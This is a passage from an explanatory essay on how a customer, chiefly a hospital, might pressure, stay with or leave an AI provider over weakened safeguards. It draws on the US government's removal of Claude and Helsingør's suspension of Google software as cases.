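| Weeks 13 to 24 | Test the replacement, run it alongside the old chatbot, then switch |
| Week 26 | End the contract and recover the data |

The letter should demand only things an outsider can check. It could ask the provider to restore the safeguards in its consumer chatbot, let independent testers try to bypass them, and publish the results by a given date. A senior person should sign it, and the reply should go to the hospital's board as well as to the manager who bought the chatbot.

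The hospital should also write to the software firm between it and the provider, because it may have far more leverage over the firm. The hospital may supply only one in every 35,000 dollars the provider receives, but it could easily supply one in twenty of the firm's. The firm might be able to put another company's model inside the same chatbot, so that patients would hardly notice the change.

The hospital has reason to look for a replacement from the first week, because a threat to leave in week 12 is not very credible if leaving would take another year. Even if the provider makes the repair, the search gives the hospital a fallback.

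Suspension works best when the contract charges by use, because payments fall at once. Under a fixed fee, the provider receives the same amount whether or not anyone uses the chatbot. The hospital would then be giving up benefits to patients only to send a signal, so it should suspend only uses that hardly benefit them.

### Staying for influence

Nearly any customer can claim, without doing anything, that it is staying to influence the provider. The claim is more believable if the customer decided in advance what would make it leave and has already spent money to make leaving possible. A customer that is serious about influence also won't expand its use of the product or appear in the provider's advertising while it waits. After a year, it should be able to name a change the provider made because it asked.

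A customer can have a good reason to keep its demands quiet for a while, because the provider may concede more in private than under public attack. The customer could give a copy of the demands to its auditors or a patients' group, with permission to publish it after the deadline for meeting them. This would make it much harder for the customer to drop the demands unnoticed.

Deadlines matter because the longer pressure goes without a result, the less likely it is ever to work. Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that pressure will eventually work on its provider and that it never will. Suppose also that, if pressure will work, there is a 50% chance of seeing a result in any three months. After three months with no result, the chance that pressure will ever work falls from 50% to 33%. After six months it is 20%, and after a year about 6%. A hospital that is still pressing its provider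 in the third year without results is no different from any other customer.

### People who depend on the service

The hospital may never have had a duty to offer night-time advice through a chatbot. But once it has told patients to use one and closed the old phone line, they stop making other arrangements. If the hospital then switches the chatbot off without warning, it wrongs them, much as a driver who had no duty to offer a stranger a lift wrongs the stranger by abandoning them halfway across a desert.

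The relative size of the harms also favours an orderly departure. If the night-time service prevents five serious injuries a year, a three-month gap would lead to 1.25 more. On the earlier estimate, three more months of the hospital's payments would cause an expected 0.0025 serious injuries, so the gap would be 500 times as harmful. A risk of catastrophe could raise the second figure a good deal, but avoiding three months of one hospital's fees would rarely justify such a gap. If the chatbot is endangering the hospital's own patients, however, the hospital has to switch off the dangerous function straight away.

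The hospital should tell patients about the change and what to use instead, in places where they will see it, including the chatbot itself. For continuity, it should put the same test questions to the old and new systems and keep nurses on the phones during the first weeks. Some patients, such as those who learned to use the old chatbot with a screen reader, will have trouble with any change, and the hospital should contact them directly.

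When it leaves, the hospital should get its records back in a format that other products can read, and then ask the software firm and the provider to delete their copies. It should keep its own copy of the conversations for as long as an injured patient might need them as evidence. Deleting every copy may protect patients' privacy, but it may also destroy a patient's only proof of what the chatbot told them.

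All of this assumes that the hospital can choose when to leave, but it may not be able to. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its newest models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it received the order at 5:21 that afternoon and had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. A hospital whose chatbot ran on either disabled model would have needed a replacement that evening.

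Reports of a similar interruption in August are probably wrong. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) claimed that some of OpenAI's business customers lost access in the middle of tasks when the company paused its largest training run, but gave no source. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training and restrictions on OpenAI's research computers, but didn't mention any customer losing access. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company also said that work on customer-facing products was continuing. As far as anyone has shown, a provider could pause dangerous research without interrupting a hospital's service.

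### Removing Claude from the US government

The US federal government, a far larger customer than any hospital, provides the best evidence of what leaving an AI provider involves. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products immediately, but gave departments that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop.

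The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government's central purchasing agency and its personnel office cut off access to Claude the same day. The Treasury had stopped using Claude by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the health department told staff to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. A hospital should do the same before it announces anything.

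The Pentagon took much longer:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allows up to six months, which would end on 27 August |
| 6 March | A memo gives offices and contractors 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A second memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | The Air Force's research laboratory tells contractors to remove Claude by 1 September |

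Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that contractors may not know which of their programs use Claude. A hospital can avoid much of this trouble by keeping a list of which of its systems use which model.

By August, over 90% of Anthropic's software was gone from the Pentagon's systems, according to an official interviewed in Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. Replacing the software takes longer. One contractor's chief executive told Air Force Times that certifying a new system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Some users delayed switching, and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute ended. An IT contractor complained that Grok, one of the alternatives, often gave inconsistent answers.

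CBS News reported on a Pentagon memo saying that exemptions from the six-month ramp-down of Anthropic use would be considered only for mission-critical work, and that only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant them. According to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), the same memo told officials to start by removing Anthropic's products from the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. This order makes sense if the customer thinks the product itself may fail. A hospital that trusts its chatbot but objects to the provider's conduct should instead start with its least critical uses, such as newsletters.

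The courts disagreed about whether the government could do any of this. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported that a federal judge in California blocked the ban in March. On 27 August, the judge ruled that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate Pentagon exclusion made under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

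The California court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, but objected to the wider punishment, including Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The distinction matters morally too. A hospital can fairly insist that its own chatbot contain no model from a reckless provider, but ordering the chatbot's supplier to drop that provider for all its other clients would impose the hospital's decision on people who may have good reasons to keep using it.

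Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over the slow and costly work of examining every use. A clean break is easier to manage and may be reasonable for a small business with three uses, but a hospital has to examine each use to find out which patients need a replacement first.

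### Google's software in Helsingør

Helsingør, the Danish town whose primary schools had to stop using Google's laptops and software in 2022, had much less warning. The data protection authority announced the ban on 14 July, during the summer holidays, because the town hadn't properly assessed the risks to pupils' data. It confirmed the ban on 18 August, when pupils were already back. On 8 September it suspended the ban for two months so that the town could fix the problems, and the schools kept using the software after that.

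Changing what Google did took far longer. In January 2024 the authority told Helsingør and 52 other municipalities that they had no legal basis for letting Google use pupils' data for some of its own purposes, such as developing new features. It gave them until August to comply. The association of Danish municipalities negotiated with Google on their behalf, and by that summer Google had agreed to change its terms.

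The software was out of use for less than two months. Nearly two years of argument followed, and that argument produced the change. The municipalities had little leverage of their own because they could hardly replace every pupil's laptop in the middle of a school year. They gained leverage by acting together, backed by a regulator that had already shown it was willing to stop the software's use.

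US agencies were obeying the president and Helsingør was obeying a regulator, so neither was acting on its own conscience. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how long leaving takes than of what it achieves. A customer that leaves by choice should find it easier, because it can wait for the end of a contract or a school year.

### Rivals, open-weight models and doing without

A customer that leaves one provider still has to do the work some other way:

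| Option | Whom the customer supports | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A rival provider | The rival, about as much as it supported the old one | The rival may be just as bad |
| An open-weight model on its own machines | Chip makers, and perhaps the developer's reputation | The customer or its software firm has to supply the safeguards |
| Doing without | Nobody in the AI industry | People lose whatever the AI did better |

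Switching to a rival is usually the quickest way to leave, but the customer should check that the rival is better on the issue that made it leave. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out that the Pentagon left Anthropic over its limits on use, and OpenAI then added some of the same ones. Conversely, a hospital that switches to a more careful provider could find that the provider drops its safeguards a year later.

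Open-weight models save on fees, and nobody can switch them off remotely. They also don't change unless the customer changes them, so a hospital that tests one in March will have the same model in June. But somebody has to install filters, watch for attacks and keep track of newly discovered faults, and most hospitals have nobody who can. Several developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, also have some of the worst safety grades. Using their models without paying them avoids funding them, but it doesn't make the models safer for patients. A hospital that rents machines to run such a model may also be paying Amazon or Google, both of which own part of Anthropic.

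Doing without AI is the only option that supports no developer, and it suits tasks that people did well in 2022. To give advice at night without a chatbot, the hospital would have to hire nurses. If they cost $500,000 a year more than the chatbot and do the job equally well, the hospital has to consider what else that money could do for patients. If the nurses catch emergencies that the chatbot misses, they may be worth hiring even if the provider has done nothing wrong.

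### What a customer still owes

Leaving ends a customer's contribution but doesn't undo any harm. If the hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice, the hospital still owes a remedy to the patients who were hurt. Some of them may not know what went wrong, so the hospital should search the old conversations for the known fault and contact the patients it finds, even though nobody would notice if it didn't.

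The customer owes much less to the victims of the provider's other products, because it contributed so little to those harms. But it may have evidence that helps them, such as a letter in which the provider admitted knowing about the fault. It should keep such documents and give them to a court or regulator that asks.

The hospital should tell the provider its real reasons for leaving. If price was half the reason, the hospital should say so, because a company that presents saving money as a matter of conscience makes other customers' objections less believable. The hospital should also say what would bring it back, since a provider that can never regain a customer has no reason to fix problems for that customer's sake.

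Other hospitals that face the same danger deserve a warning. The hospital can send its test results to its hospital association and report serious incidents to the regulator. It should stick to what it can show, and separate what it saw in its own transcripts from what it read in a newspaper. Software firms sometimes offer a refund in exchange for silence, and the hospital shouldn't accept one that stops it from warning people about a danger to patients.

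Finally, a customer that left over safety can't choose its next supplier on price alone. A customer that leaves Anthropic because it weakened a pledge, then signs up for Grok because it is cheaper, has made matters worse. The hospital should ask the new provider the questions the old one failed to answer, and ask them again before the first renewal. Its duties end once it has dealt with its own patients, explained itself and passed on what it knows.

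### The hospital decides

Suppose that twelve weeks have passed since the hospital sent its letter, and that the facts are one of these two sets:

| | Facts that favour staying | Facts that favour leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's response | It restored the safeguards, and outside testers confirmed it | It promised a review and missed both deadlines |
| Serious injuries the chatbot prevents | Five a year | Five a year |
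| Best replacement | Prevents three a year and needs nine months | Prevents five a year and needs three months |
| Software firm | Can't change the model | Can change the model |
| Cost of switching | $300,000 | $20,000 |

With the first set of facts, the hospital should stay. Leaving would lead to two more serious injuries a year among its patients, and the provider has done what the hospital asked. The hospital should renew for one year rather than three, stop using the provider's model for billing and newsletters, and keep working on the replacement in case the repair doesn't last.

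With the second set, the hospital should leave. It should keep the night-time advice running until the software firm has changed the model and nurses have checked the new answers, which should take about three months, and end everything else now. By the earlier estimate, leaving might prevent only a hundredth of a serious injury a year, so the hospital can't claim that it is rescuing anyone. But patients would lose nothing and the hospital very little, and the provider has had a fair chance to respond. If the hospital renewed anyway, the provider would learn that it can ignore the hospital's deadlines, and it would take the next hospital's letter less seriously.

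If switching cost $1 million a year rather than $20,000 once, the hospital should stay for another year instead of leaving now. The $1 million could pay for eight or nine nurses, who would probably prevent far more injuries than leaving would. During that year, the hospital should tell the provider that its answer was not good enough and find a cheaper way to switch.
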